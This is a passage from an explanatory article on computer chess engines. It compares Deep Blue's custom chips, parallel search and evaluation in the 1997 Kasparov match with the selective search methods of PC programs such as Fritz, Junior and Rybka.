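The new chip was a complete chess machine. Hsu spent more than three years on the first version, which played in 1996, and then revised it for 1997. The revised chip had about 1.5 million transistors, roughly 40 times as many as the old move generator, and used more than half of its area to evaluate positions. Hsu considered the amount of adjustable chess knowledge on the chip more important than its speed.

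For each position, the chip worked through these steps:

1. The move generator checks, as Belle's did, that the previous move was legal. If it was not, the chip goes back.
2. If the position lies at the set depth, the fast evaluation produces a score in one clock cycle. It adds up the large, simple terms, such as the value of each piece on its square and whether a pawn can outrun the enemy king.
3. If this score is clearly good enough for the side to move, the chip accepts it. If the score is very bad, the chip looks for a capture or another forcing move that might win something.
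4. If the score lies in between, the slow evaluation scans the board one file at a time, which takes 11 cycles. It covers king safety, pawn structure, pins, trapped pieces and many other matters. The chip then accepts the full score or goes on to forcing moves.

Splitting the evaluation into fast and slow parts meant that, at realistic depths, only about 15 percent of positions needed the slow one. A full-width search includes so many bad moves that, at 12 plies, 60 to 90 percent of the final positions are more than a pawn away from the expected balance. If one side has lost a queen, the details of its pawn structure can't matter. The chip decided which positions needed the slow evaluation by keeping a smoothed average of recent slow scores, since closely related positions tend to have similar scores.

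The move generator used Belle's two rounds of signals, with additions. To find checks, it sent signals outward from all the attacking pieces and backward from the enemy king at the same time. A piece could give check from any square where matching signals met. The 1997 version could also generate moves that attacked enemy pieces. Hsu noted that some of these operations would take too much computation in software.

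Search control was the simplest part. Ordinary alpha-beta stores two limits for every ply, the scores each side can already guarantee itself. Hsu's circuit tested only whether a position was better or worse than a single value, so it did not need to store these limits. Finding an exact score, however, took repeated searches. If a score could have 64 possible values, for example, the controlling computer could find it in six searches by halving the range each time, and it could often run several of these searches at once on different chips.

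Published estimates of how much ordinary computing the chip replaced differ widely. In 1995 Hsu and colleagues assumed 2,000 to 3,000 general-purpose instructions per position. Hsu's later slides imply 10,000 to 40,000, and by 1999 he wrote of up to 40,000. The chip's evaluation grew by only about a quarter between 1996 and 1997, which can't explain a rise of 13 to 20 times. The 40,000 figure may apply only to positions that need the full slow evaluation. If 15 percent of positions took 40,000 instructions and the rest took very few, the average would be closer to 6,000. Yet Hsu treated 40,000 as an average when he put Deep Blue's sustained speed at 8 trillion operations per second. At the 126 million positions per second that Deep Blue averaged in the 1997 match, the estimates range from 0.25 to 5 trillion instructions per second, which is too wide a range to show how large a general-purpose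 computer would have been needed to do the same work.

### Master, workers and chips

The 1997 machine had 480 chess chips in an IBM RS/6000 SP, a supercomputer with 30 linked processors that each controlled 16 chips. One processor acted as the master and the others as workers. In a 12-ply search, the master searched the first four plies in software, which produced about a thousand positions. All 30 processors then searched the next four plies, which produced about a million. The chips searched the last four plies and ran the quiescence search beyond them.

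Software therefore controlled two thirds of the depth while examining less than one percent of the positions. This let the team use complicated methods where a mistake would affect the most positions and rewrite them when necessary without slowing the machine much. ChipTest had used the same division of work in its seven-week rush, on a far smaller scale.

Deep Blue's 480 chips could each examine 2 to 2.5 million positions per second, so together they could in theory examine 960 million to 1.2 billion. According to Campbell and colleagues, the average in the 1997 match, over all searches longer than a minute, was 126 million, or 10 to 13 percent of the theoretical speed. Deep Blue examined about 100 million positions per second when there were many forcing lines and close to 200 million in quiet positions. The often-quoted figure of 200 million is therefore well above its average speed. The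 highest sustained speed in the match was 330 million.

Most of the chips' capacity went unused because the work was hard to divide among them. Alpha-beta saves effort by using the result of one search to cut short the next, so at many positions the machine had to finish searching the first move before it could safely search the others in parallel. At the end of each iteration, every processor had to wait for the slowest. Search extensions made some jobs far larger than others, and the software could not predict which ones. It stopped any chip that had examined more than 8,000 positions, which took about four milliseconds, and split the job into smaller ones. The worst bottleneck was the master processor, which could not hand out work fast enough, so the team gave every worker a spare job to start on while it waited for the next.

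A parallel search also examines positions that a single chip would have skipped, so a count of positions understates the loss. Parallel efficiency, the gain in speed over one chip divided by the number of chips, is a better measure. On one processor with 24 chips, searches ran about 18 times as fast as with one chip in quiet positions, an efficiency of 75 percent, but only 7 times as fast in tactical ones, or about 30 percent. For the full machine, the builders had only indirect evidence, which suggested about 12 percent in quiet positions and 8 percent in tactical ones. At those rates, the 480 chips were equivalent to about 38 to 58 chips running at full efficiency.

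The speed of 126 million positions per second was still close to the 150 million the team had calculated it needed. In 1995 it had planned a much larger machine, with up to 1,024 chips and an effective speed of about a billion positions per second.

Deep Blue reached an average full-width depth of 12.2 plies in three minutes. At 126 million positions per second, this implies an effective branching factor of about 7.1, between 6.6 for Cray Blitz and 8.6 for Belle in 1983. Deep Blue examined nearly 800 times as many positions per move as Belle and searched about four plies deeper. The builders' tests showed that it would have searched two plies deeper still if it had spent less effort on extensions, and its branching factor would then have been about 5.4.

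### Extensions on credit

The builders gave up those two plies deliberately. Deep Thought had lost a correspondence match to Mike Valvo, who saw further ahead than the machine, and the team concluded that no uniform search could follow forcing lines as deeply as strong players do. They wanted a full-width search to guard against simple errors and a much deeper search of the lines that mattered.

These lines usually alternate between threats and forced replies. If the program searched two plies deeper for every such pair, the search might never end. Deep Blue instead gave forced moves credit, in quarters of a ply, and extended the search only when enough credit had built up. A single forced reply, which is easy to search through, added too little to trigger an extension, but several in one line could add enough, since they show that something critical may be happening.

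The program tracked each side's credit separately. When a side's credit reached 2 or more, the program extended the search by the smallest whole number of plies that brought the credit back to 2 or below. A credit of 2.5 gave one extra ply and a credit of 3.25 gave two. If Black makes three forced moves in a line and earns 0.75 for each, the first two bring Black's credit to 1.5, which is too low for an extension. The third brings it to 2.25, so the search goes one ply deeper and Black's credit falls to 1.25. White's credit also falls by one ply, though not below zero. Without this deduction, a line in which both sides played their best moves could have earned credit on every turn, and the search would have exploded.

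A move that was much better than every alternative earned the most credit toward a deeper search, as in the original singular extensions. If two or three moves were good, each earned less. When a player had only one legal move, usually to get out of check, the program could safely extend the search by a full two plies because there were no alternatives to examine. It also gave credit for replies to threats, which it detected by letting one side pass and checking whether that side quickly lost something. It never counted a move as forced if the move already fell short of what its side could expect.

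Campbell and his colleagues tried the method on two positions from the 1997 match, using a single-processor version of Deep Blue. At the twelfth iteration, the software had to search at least eight plies but reached 23 in one position and 24 in the other. They estimated that the hardware took the longest lines to 39 or 40 plies. The second position had looked quiet, which suggested to them that a quick look at a position doesn't always show how forcing its main lines are.

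The chips supported only simple extensions. Hsu had some evidence that the machine would play significantly better if the full method continued up to the quiescence search, but he judged it too risky to build into the circuits in the time he had.

### Eight thousand features

Deep Blue's evaluation function had about 8,000 features, each with a value that the software could change. The features fell into 38 groups, and most of them came from combining a smaller number of observations. In the group for rooks on files, for example, a few observations produced hundreds of entries.

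Suppose White has castled on the king's side and has a rook on d1, with no white pawn on the d-file. Black has castled on the queen's side, with the king on c8, and has pawns on c7 and d6. When the slow evaluation reaches the d-file, it notes five things about White's rooks:

| Observation | Possible values | In this position |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an enemy pawn on the file? | 2 | Yes, on d6 |
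| What blocks the file or protects that pawn? | 4 | Another pawn protects it |
| Is there a white pawn on the file? | 2 | No |
| How many white rooks are on the file and not behind a white pawn? | 3 | One |
| How central is the file? | 4 | Most central |

Multiplying the possibilities gives 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 192 entries for White, and Black has a separate table of the same size. The entry for this combination contains a basic value, which goes directly into the score, and two multipliers that apply when the file is next to the enemy king. One multiplier is for kings castled on opposite sides and the other for kings on the same side. Here the d-file is next to the king on c8. If the basic value were 20 and the multiplier 1.5, the rook would add 20 to the general score and 30 to the attack on Black's king. The chip then scaled the king-safety part by the material left on the board, so that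 this part kept most of its value with nearly all the pieces present and almost none in an endgame.

The grandmaster Joel Benjamin, whom IBM had engaged to find weaknesses in Deep Blue, pointed out that it is sometimes better to line up rooks behind a pawn and keep the option of opening the file at the best moment. Beginners learn to put rooks on a file that is already open, meaning it has no pawns, but the opponent can usually respond by exchanging them. Hsu added a rule that if the pawn in front of a rook could capture an enemy pawn, the rook received about half the value it would get on an open file. Campbell and his colleagues considered this feature critically important in the second game of the 1997 match, in which Deep Blue massed its pieces on a closed file while Kasparov could only defend.

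Before each search, a program on the master set the feature values to suit the current position and loaded them into the chips, much as Hitech's oracle had done. The values could again go out of date during the search, but Deep Blue partly solved this by scaling features such as king safety and passed pawns according to the pieces in each position it scored. Rerunning the program deeper in the search would probably have helped further, but the program was too slow.

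### What the builders left undone

Campbell and his colleagues acknowledged that the machine's chips had no transposition table and so repeated some of their work. The software's own table reduced this repetition, as did limiting hardware searches to four or five plies in the middlegame. The 1995 plan included up to four boards of memory for a table that the chips could use. The chips IBM built could connect to an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. The FPGA could have provided a table, new evaluation features and better search control, but the team ran out of time and never used it.

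Deep Blue also did little pruning beyond alpha-beta. Null-move pruning was already known, but the team thought the early research gave too little evidence to justify building it into the hardware, and they believed the machine was fast enough without it. They added a rule of their own, which abandoned a line if the same position could have arisen from a different move earlier. It made little difference except in blocked positions with few pieces. By 2001 they acknowledged that later research, including Heinz's, suggested that more pruning might have improved the search significantly.

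Because the circuits were fixed once IBM had manufactured the chips, the team had to do without any feature they had missed or imitate it with the ones they had. The 8,000 features were also too many to tune properly, and the team set most of the values by hand.

Automatic tools helped in two cases. One tool varied the weights of selected features and identified features whose weights never settled, a sign that those features were too crude. This led Hsu to redesign the circuits for rooks on files, king safety and mobility. Another tool compared the machine's choices with those of strong players and found that the weights for the pawns sheltering a king were too low. The team raised them shortly before the 1997 match. Hsu later told the Computer History Museum that they had raised the king-safety values so far that some reached the highest number the circuit could hold. Deep Blue could then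 no longer distinguish a bad king position from a terrible one, and he linked this to odd-looking play around its own king in the first game.

### The matches of 1996 and 1997

The first version of Deep Blue played Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996. The score was 2–2 after four games. By then Kasparov had found the machine's weaknesses, as he had predicted the best players would, and he won the last two games to take the match 4–2. The rematch took place in New York in May 1997.

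| | Deep Thought 2 | Deep Blue, 1996 | Deep Blue, 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess processors or chips | 14–24 | 216 | 480 |
| Positions per second | 4–7 million | 50–100 million | 100–200 million |
| Groups of evaluation features | 4 | 32 | 38 |
| Result against Kasparov | No match | Lost 2–4 | Won 3.5–2.5 |

The machine roughly doubled in speed between the two matches. The team left the parallel search largely as it was, although Hsu thought more work on the software could have made the search two to four times faster. They spent most of their time on the evaluation function, which grew from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000. The new chip could also detect repeated positions, which the old one could not.

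Benjamin had beaten a 24-chip version of the 1996 machine 2–0, which persuaded the team that he would make a good adviser. He now played against the computer every day and took moves back until he found where it went wrong. The team added many of the new features to address problems that appeared in these games or in the 1996 match. During the rematch, the team adjusted the weights between games.

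They also prepared openings with Benjamin and three other grandmasters. Their opening book contained only about 4,000 positions, and none of the lines prepared specially for Kasparov occurred in the match. Outside the book, Deep Blue drew on a collection of 700,000 games. It gave a bonus of up to half a pawn to moves that strong players had often chosen with good results, then searched as usual.

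The sixth and last game is the best evidence that knowledge mattered as well as speed. Deep Blue gave up a knight for a pawn in the opening, which left it the equivalent of two pawns behind. But its evaluation put it about one pawn ahead, because the attack on Kasparov's king counted for three pawns. Deep Blue therefore kept attacking instead of trying to win material back, and Kasparov soon resigned. Hsu believed the 1996 version would have lost from the same position because it gave king safety too little weight.

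Doubling the speed would have added about 77 rating points by the usual rule of 200 points per ply. The change in the match score, from 2 points out of 6 to 3.5, corresponds to about 180. This fits the team's view that better knowledge accounted for a good part of the improvement, but two six-game matches are far too few to measure it. The 1997 score was 0.58 as a fraction of the available points, with a standard error of 0.20 by the formula Heinz used. That formula overstates the error when many games are drawn, but even with a much smaller error, Kasparov could have been the stronger player. Hsu calculated a performance rating of about 2875 for Deep Blue and warned against taking it too seriously.

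The full 1997 machine played only Kasparov. Deep Blue Jr., a version with one processor and 24 chips, a twentieth of the full machine's total, played more often. In 1997 it beat the grandmasters Larry Christiansen and Michael Rohde by 1.5–0.5 each. Against the grandmasters who worked on the project, whose ratings averaged in the high 2500s, it won more than three points for every one it lost. Hsu estimated its rating at above 2700, which would have placed it among the ten best players in the world.

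## How did PC programs play well while searching far fewer positions?

PC programs gained depth by searching most lines to less than the full depth and skipping some altogether. Until the mid-1970s, most chess programs had also searched selectively, using chess knowledge to choose a few plausible moves in each position and ignoring the rest. According to *Verified Null-Move Pruning* (David-Tabibi and Netanyahu, 2008), these earlier programs overlooked tactics and often lost to full-width programs once those could search five plies or more. The custom machines from Belle to Deep Blue all used full-width search.

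The PC programs of the 1990s were selective in a safer way than the earlier plausible-move programs, which dropped moves because they looked bad. The newer methods mostly drop a line only after a shallow search suggests that it won't matter. Heinz (1999) wrote that full-width programs lost their dominance around 1990, when null-move pruning became popular on microcomputers.

### Null-move pruning

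Null-move pruning assumes that a player always has a move at least as good as passing. The rules of chess don't allow passing, but a program can search the position as if a player had passed. If White would stand well enough even after Black moved twice in a row, White's best real move should be at least as good, so the program doesn't need to find it.

Suppose White is to move, a rook ahead, with six plies left to search. Black can hold White to +1 by choosing a different move earlier. If this position is worth +1 or more to White, Black will avoid it, so the program can stop searching it.

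1. The program lets White pass, which leaves the pieces where they are and gives Black the move.
2. It searches Black's moves to a reduced depth. The pass uses one ply, and the program subtracts a further R plies, where R is usually 2 or 3. With R = 2, three plies remain.
3. If the most Black can do with the free move is win a knight, White's lead falls from +5 to +2. This is still above +1, so the program abandons the position without trying any of White's real moves.
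4. If Black could win White's queen instead, the score would fall to −4. The pass has then settled nothing, and the program searches White's moves in the usual way.

If each ply multiplies the work by 6, the search after the pass covers 6³ = 216 positions, while a normal search of the position covers 6⁶ = 46,656. A failed pass therefore adds less than half a percent to the work, while a successful one saves nearly all of it. If passing leads to checkmate, it also shows that the opponent has a serious threat, and many programs then extend the search.

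A program does not pass when the side to move is in check, because the opponent could then capture the king. It also does not allow two passes in a row, because that would only restore the original position.

Quiescence search already relied on a form of this assumption. It lets the side to move accept the current score instead of making a capture, and Heinz (1999), in *Futility Pruning at Frontier Nodes*, pointed out that this amounts to a null move with no search after it. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) says that Adelson-Velsky and colleagues probably made the first academic mention of null-move pruning.

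### When a pass gives the wrong answer

In some positions, called zugzwang, every legal move harms the player who has to make it. Suppose White has a king on d5 and a pawn on e4, and Black has a king on f4 and a pawn on e5. Each king protects its own pawn and attacks the other. If White is to move, the king must stop protecting e4, Black takes the pawn, and White loses. But if the program lets White pass, Black has to give up the pawn on e5. The search after the pass then finds a win for White, so the program may stop searching and wrongly score the original position as winning for White.

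Zugzwang is rare in the middlegame but common in endgames with only kings and pawns, so programs usually switch off null-move pruning in those endgames. Heinz kept it on for longer in his program, DarkThought, until one side had only a king and pawns. He explained in *Search Engine* (1999) that the extra search depth helped far more than the occasional zugzwang error hurt. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), zugzwang matters more in Othello, where programs either avoid null moves or use them differently.

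The reduced depth causes a separate problem because the search may stop just before it reaches a threat. *A better type of adaptive null move pruning* (Romstad, 2003) gives the example of a white pawn on f6 and a white queen on h6, near Black's king. White threatens checkmate by moving the queen to g7. If Black passes near the end of the search, no normal plies remain, and the quiescence search examines only captures. The queen's move to g7 captures nothing, so the program misses the mate and treats passing as safe for Black.

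David-Tabibi and Netanyahu proposed verified null-move pruning as a remedy. When the result of a pass indicates that the search of a position can stop, the program reduces the remaining depth by one ply and searches the real moves anyway. Deeper in that part of the tree, it stops on the result of a pass without this check, as usual. If no real move is as good as the pass, the program has found a zugzwang, and it searches the position again at the original depth.

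They compared the methods on 138 tactical positions, using a research program called Genesis:

| Method | Positions searched, 9 plies | Positions searched, 10 plies | Growth | Solved at 9 plies | Solved at 10 plies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 1 | 1.65 billion | 11.04 billion | 6.7 | 64 | 71 |
| R = 2 | 0.60 billion | 1.89 billion | 3.1 | 62 | 66 |
| R = 3 | 0.27 billion | 0.86 billion | 3.2 | 53 | 65 |
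| Verified, R = 3 | 0.45 billion | 1.45 billion | 3.2 | 60 | 71 |

At equal depth, heavier pruning makes the program miss more. In another test, on 434 positions with a forced mate in four moves, an eight-ply search found 433 of the mates with R = 1 but only 385 with R = 2. However, heavier pruning also reduces the work needed to reach a given depth, so the program can search deeper. In the table, a ten-ply search with R = 2 examined only 15 percent more positions than a nine-ply search with R = 1, and it solved two more problems. The program lost little in tactics and searched a ply deeper everywhere else.

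The growth figures vary more than the table shows. On a different set of 869 positions, searches with R = 2 grew by a factor of 3.2 from nine plies to ten, then by 6.2 from ten to eleven. Alpha-beta trees grow by different factors at odd and even depths, as the rounding in Marsland's formula implies. Over the two plies, growth averaged a factor of 4.4 per ply with R = 2 and 3.1 with R = 3.

### Late moves and hopeless positions

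Null-move pruning saves work when the side to move has a good position. When its position is bad, passing only makes it worse, and the program must check every legal move to show that none helps. Late move reductions save work in these positions. Mediocre Chess's *Late move reduction (LMR)* draws the same contrast between the two methods.

Tord Romstad, who wrote the program Glaurung, explained the method in *Re: About history pruning* (2005). If a program orders its moves well, any good move is almost always among the first few. The program therefore searches the first few moves to full depth. If none is good enough, it searches the others to a reduced depth, and repeats the search at full depth for any that do better than expected. Romstad warned that reducing every late move was too dangerous, and said most programmers exempted captures, promotions and checks. Many also kept statistics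 on how often each move had worked earlier in the search, which gave the method its older name, "history pruning". Romstad thought he was alone in preferring the name "late move reductions", but it is the one still used.

As a rough example, suppose a position has 35 moves and each extra ply triples the work. If the program searches four moves fully and the other 31 one ply less deeply, the total work equals 4 + 31/3, or about 14, full searches instead of 35. If it searches the 31 two plies less deeply, the total is about seven.

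Regan makes a similar argument for the whole tree. Even with perfect ordering, alpha-beta has to examine all the moves at every second ply, so the work grows by a factor of about √35, or 5.9, for each ply. If reductions make the work on all but four moves negligible, the factor falls to √4 = 2. Chess Programming Wiki's *Late Move Reductions* reports factors below 2. Late move reductions had existed in various forms for years but became widespread only in 2005, after the open-source programs Fruit and Glaurung used them, so they can't explain much of what PC programs achieved in the 1990s.

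Futility pruning works at the very end of the search, where most of the positions are. Suppose White has one ply left, is three pawns behind, and already has a line elsewhere that guarantees a level score. A quiet move rarely gains as much as two pawns at once. Even if one did, White would still be a pawn behind, so the program skips the quiet moves and tries only checks and large captures. It applies the rule whenever

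material balance + margin ≤ score already guaranteed.

In *Theory* (1999), Heinz recommended a margin of at least two pawns with one ply left. With two plies left, the position has more time to change unexpectedly, so he used a margin of five to six pawns. Deep Blue's chip similarly saved time by skipping the slow evaluation of lopsided positions, but it still had to visit each of them.

PC programs combined several such rules. In multi-cut pruning, for example, the program first searches a position's moves to a shallow depth. If several of them are good enough to end the search there, it assumes that at least one would also be good enough at full depth.

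### One memory for every ply

A PC program can use its transposition table at every ply because the same software runs the whole search. Deep Blue used a table only in the part of the search that ran in software, which examined less than one percent of the positions.

The number of repeated positions rises quickly with depth. If each side makes three moves that don't interfere with one another, each side's moves can come in 3! = 6 orders, which gives 36 routes to the same position. A program that keeps a table of searched positions at that depth needs to search the position only once. Endgames contain even more repetition, because kings can reach the same squares by many paths.

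The table's stored moves also improve move ordering, which late move reductions depend on. *Complete Implementation of WXF Chinese Chess Rules* (2024) reports that Rustic, a teaching program, reached three plies in two minutes without ordering its captures, and nine plies when it tried the most valuable victim first and the least valuable attacker first. Belle's circuits had delivered captures in this order.

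According to Heinz, the methods in DarkThought together reduced its effective branching factor to between 2 and 3. The program regularly searched 11 to 13 plies within a minute in ordinary middlegame positions, about the same nominal depth as Deep Blue reached in three minutes.

### Eighteen plies and twelve

In 2006, Deep Fritz, the multiprocessor version of Fritz, played the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, in Bonn. The search figures in a photograph of a computer screen from the match can be compared directly with Deep Blue's. *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6.1)* (Friedel, 2022) reports that after 28 seconds the screen showed a depth of 18 plies, with selective lines to 53, at 9.46 million positions per second.

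| | Deep Blue, 1997 | Deep Fritz, 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Positions per second | 126 million (average) | 9.46 million |
| Time | 180 seconds | 28 seconds |
| Positions searched | 22.7 billion | 265 million |
| Depth in plies | 12.2 | 18 |
| Implied effective branching factor | 7.1 | 2.9 |

As before, the last row is a root of the number of positions. For Deep Fritz, 265 million to the power 1/18 is about 2.9. Deep Fritz searched 86 times fewer positions than Deep Blue and reported almost six more plies. With Deep Blue's branching factor, it would have reached about ten plies.

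This comparison is less favourable to Deep Fritz than it looks, because the photograph shows an endgame, where there are fewer legal moves and more transpositions, and White had only one good move, a capture. According to notes on the first game of the match, the program also searched 18 plies or more in that game, so the depth in the photograph was probably not a one-off. However, the players had already exchanged queens in the first game.

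Deep Blue also used much of its search on extensions. Without them, its factor would have been about 5.4, still well above 2.9, so extensions account for less than half of the difference.

The growth factor per ply also depends on how it is calculated. In the ten-ply searches with R = 3, Genesis examined an average of 6.2 million positions per search, and the tenth root of that number is 4.8. Yet going from nine plies to ten multiplied the work by only 3.2. The root spreads fixed costs, such as quiescence search, over all the plies, so it can't be compared with the growth from one ply to the next.

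The largest difficulty in comparing the two machines' search depths is that the figures measure different things. Deep Blue's 12.2 plies covered every legal move except those that alpha-beta had proved irrelevant. *Chess AI* (2021), which describes the later program Stockfish, explains that a modern program's reported depth does not guarantee such coverage, because the program searches some lines further and others less far.

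Null moves alone can make a search miss a lot. Suppose Black is to move in an 18-ply search with R = 2, and White has a slow plan of attack. Each pass by Black uses three plies, and White's next move uses one more, so Black can pass with 18, 14, 10, 6 and 2 plies left. White gets four free moves, followed by any captures in the quiescence search. If White has gained nothing by then, the program scores Black as safe. The search would miss a plan that needs five quiet moves before its first capture, whereas a 12-ply full-width search gives White six moves. This is close to the worst case, and Fritz's own settings may have been different, but it shows why an 18-ply selective search can't be counted as six plies deeper than a 12-ply full-width search.

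The extra depth from selective search was still very useful in practice. Most games are decided by threats that appear within a few moves, and a selective program can follow those threats much further than a full-width search could at the same speed.

### Fritz

Frans Morsch wrote Fritz, which the German company ChessBase began selling in 1991. He described its search in a statement that ChessBase (2021) reprinted. Fritz was built around null moves. It let one side move twice, and if that side still had no high score, its first move had contained no threat and didn't need a full search. Morsch said this made the program ten times as fast, and admitted that it caused a few oversights. By the earlier formula, a tenfold gain is worth about 2.1 plies at a branching factor of 3. Morsch gave no test results for the tenfold figure, but it is plausible, because going from R = 1 to R = 3 saved Genesis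 a factor of 13 at ten plies.

The search did not make up for all the gaps in the evaluation. In the first game against Kramnik, Deep Fritz declined to exchange a bishop for a knight and ended up in a difficult endgame, while still rating the position as nearly equal. Matthias Wüllenweber of ChessBase said programmers feared opponents who locked the pawns together, because a program that could find no long forcing lines would play without understanding the position. He said Fritz had skipped recent computer tournaments because preparing for a human opponent was different work.

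### Junior

Junior shows that a program could search selectively without null-move pruning. Amir Ban, who began writing chess programs in 1985, developed it with Shay Bushinsky, who joined him in 1993 to work on evaluation and optimisation. In 1999 Ban said Junior's only forward pruning was razoring, which he defined as searching a move to a slightly reduced depth instead of skipping it. Chess Programming Wiki's *Junior* collects his posts on the subject.

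Junior also counted depth differently. It displayed depth in half-plies, so a depth of 12 meant that it had searched every line to only six plies. Ban considered everything beyond that to be extensions in the usual sense. He said a user who set Junior to depth 12 should be able to find a seven-ply sequence that it would miss, but that such sequences would be hard to find if he was doing his job well. In the middlegame, at tournament speed, Junior typically displayed 14 to 16, which is higher than Deep Blue's 12.2 but means that it had searched every line to only seven or eight plies.

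In 1998 Ban offered a rough conversion between four commercial programs, then advised readers to forget it because the truth was more complicated:

| Program | Displayed depth |
|---|---|
| Genius | 6 |
| Rebel | 8 |
| Fritz 5 | 10 |
| Junior | 12 |

The sales page for ChessBase's *junior 12* describes the program in less exact terms. It advertises special search techniques and an enterprising style, with sacrifices whenever the program sees a chance. Bushinsky had said more plainly in ChessBase's *Kasparov knows more about Deep Junior than we do* (2003) that he and Ban had not planned a style and did not know how to produce one. He said they made changes and then discovered how the program played.

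There is some evidence, however, that Junior's evaluation was unusual. Bushinsky said the program had been behind in material in every game when it won a world title in 2001, scoring 8 points out of 9. To do this without losing a game, Junior must have given real weight to things other than material, though the results alone can't show how.

### Rybka

When Doggers, in *Rybka's immortal game*, asked in 2006 what made Rybka strong, its author, the international master Vasik Rajlich, named evaluation first. He also said he put selective search ahead of brute force. To illustrate better evaluation, he showed an endgame where White was a pawn ahead but had limited winning chances. Fritz 5.32 scored it at +1.00, the value of the pawn, and Fritz 9 at +0.86. Rybka 1.0 was much too optimistic, at +1.30, but Rybka 1.2 gave +0.57. One position chosen by the programmer can't prove that his evaluation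 is better in general, but it does show how quickly he could correct a weakness.

Jeroen Noomen, who prepared Rybka's openings, ran about 650 test games in which Rybka 2.2 scored 65 percent against Fritz 10. That corresponds to a lead of about 108 rating points, with a 95 percent range of roughly 80 to 136. Noomen, too, thought evaluation was the reason, and was scathing about other programs' evaluations. But the results depend on the whole program, so they don't show how much of the lead came from evaluation and how much from search. Rajlich did not publish the source code, and how much Rybka drew on Fruit was later disputed.

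Rybka's displayed depth understated how deeply it searched, whereas Junior's overstated it. According to Regan, Rybka treated its last four levels of search as one unit, so a reported depth of 10 was closer to 13 or 14 in other programs.

### Changing a program and changing a chip

Selective search needs constant adjustment. A programmer has to choose R, decide which moves to reduce, set the futility margins and check that the rules don't interfere with one another. On a PC, the programmer can edit a few lines of code, compile the program and play the new version against the old one. Verified null-move pruning, for instance, needed only a few extra lines. In 100 games between two copies of Genesis, the version with verification and R = 3 scored 68.5 points against standard pruning with R = 2.

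Deep Blue's team could not change the search method in its chips once IBM had manufactured them. If a later article showed that null moves worked well, a PC programmer could try them the same day, but a chip designer would have to wait for the next chip.

Automatic games also let programmers measure small improvements, provided they played enough of them. Near an even score, the formula that Heinz used for match results gives a 95 percent margin of about

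680 / √n rating points,

where n is the number of games. Draws make the true margin somewhat smaller. After 100 games, it is about 68 points, which is more than most single changes are worth. Mark Lefler found this in 2007, when he raised R from 3 to 4 in some positions far from the end of the search. Chess Programming Wiki's *Null Move Pruning Test Results* records a gain of just over 50 points in a 100-game match against the old version, then only about 20 against a range of opponents. Both results were within the margin of error.

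In the forum thread *move count based pruning* (2010), a programmer reported a gain of 20 rating points after 1,300 games from a rule that skipped moves late in the move list. The margin of error for that many games is about 19 points, so the change probably helped, but the size of the gain was uncertain. If a fast game lasts three minutes, one PC can play 1,300 games in 65 hours, and ten PCs can play them overnight. Confirming a gain of five points would take about 18,500 games.

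Programmers sometimes changed a program on less evidence. During Junior's 2003 match with Kasparov, Bushinsky and Ban changed the program between games. After it played a pawn move they disliked in the second game, they changed it to choose a knight move instead. Bushinsky admitted that this was dangerous with so little time for testing, and that they sometimes learned only during a game that a change had been a mistake.

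By 2010 programmers could also automate the adjustments. David-Tabibi, Koppel and Netanyahu (2010), in *Optimizing Selective Search in Chess*, worked with Falcon, a grandmaster-level program whose search settings had taken eight years to tune by hand. They discarded those settings and began with ten random sets of 18 values, covering null moves, futility pruning, multi-cut pruning and extensions. Falcon used each set to try to solve 879 tactical positions, searching at most 500,000 positions for each one. The sets that needed the least searching were the most likely to pass their values on to the next generation, with some random changes. After 50 generations, the best set needed 199 million positions for the whole test, down from 226 million at the start. The full experiment searched about 110 billion positions, which would take about 30 hours on a PC that searches a million per second.

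The new settings were then tested in games, because a program can get better at test positions without playing better chess. They scored 714 out of 1,000 against randomly chosen settings, a lead of 159 Elo points. Over 300 games, they beat Crafty, Hyatt's successor to Cray Blitz, by 178.5 to 121.5. Against the hand-tuned Falcon, they scored 152.5 to 147.5. The margin of error in that match was about 39 Elo points either way, too large to tell which version was stronger, but the result does show that the automatic method had come close to matching eight years of manual work.

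## What did the custom machines cost, and how far ahead of PC programs were they?

Belle cost about $17,000, according to the Computer History Museum. The supercomputer that ran Cray Blitz when Belle beat it in 1982 cost $10 million, nearly 600 times as much. By Hyatt's figures for 1983, Belle examined eight times as many positions per second as Cray Blitz, or more than 4,500 times as many per dollar.

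This comparison makes Belle look like a better bargain than it was. Hyatt's team only borrowed time on a Cray, which nobody bought to play chess, while Belle was built solely for that purpose. The $17,000 is also too small to include salaries for Thompson and Condon, so it probably covers only the parts.

A PC program cost its user far less still. In 1995 a copy of Fritz 3 sold for under 200 German marks, and in 2007 the home version of Deep Fritz cost $137.50 (Alterio, 2007, *Deep Blue victory still a milestone 10 years later*). These prices exclude the PC, which most customers had bought for other reasons. They are also a poor guide to development costs. Ban, for instance, had been writing chess programs for ten years by 1995. Buyers shared the cost of such work, whereas a single company or university paid for each custom machine.

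### People and years

| Machine | Institution | People | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belle | Bell Laboratories | 2 | Three versions between 1977 and 1980 |
| Hitech | Carnegie Mellon | 6 | In tournaments by 1985, with a year spent rebuilding its pattern recognisers |
| Deep Thought | Carnegie Mellon | 5 | Six months to design the chip and four more to get working copies; first played in 1988 |
| Deep Thought 2 | IBM | 4 | First played in 1991 |
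| Deep Blue | IBM | 6 | More than three years for the first chip, then a revision for 1997 |

The team sizes here come mostly from tournament entries and team lists, so they leave out occasional helpers. Chessprogramming wiki's *ACM 1988* names six people for Hitech and five for Deep Thought, and COMPUTE! (1990) described the Deep Thought team as five graduate students. *The 22d Annual ACM International Computer Chess Championship* (Kopec, Newborn and Valvo, 1992) credits Deep Thought 2 to Hsu and Campbell, with contributions from Joe Hoane and Jerry Brody. The Computer History Museum's *IBM Deep Blue Team* adds C.J. Tan and Joel Benjamin to those four.

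According to Schaeffer and Plaat's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (1997), Benjamin worked full-time on Deep Blue from August 1996, and other IBM researchers apparently helped. One was Gerry Tesauro, whose backgammon program played at the level of the best humans, and who used a neural network to help tune Deep Blue's evaluation.

Most microcomputer programs in the same tournaments had one or two authors. Marty Hirsch wrote M Chess, Richard Lang wrote the program for the Mephisto chess computers, and Don Dailey and Larry Kaufman wrote Socrates. The custom machines therefore took a few times as many people to build as the commercial programs, but the difference in hardware was much larger.

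### What IBM spent and what it claimed in return

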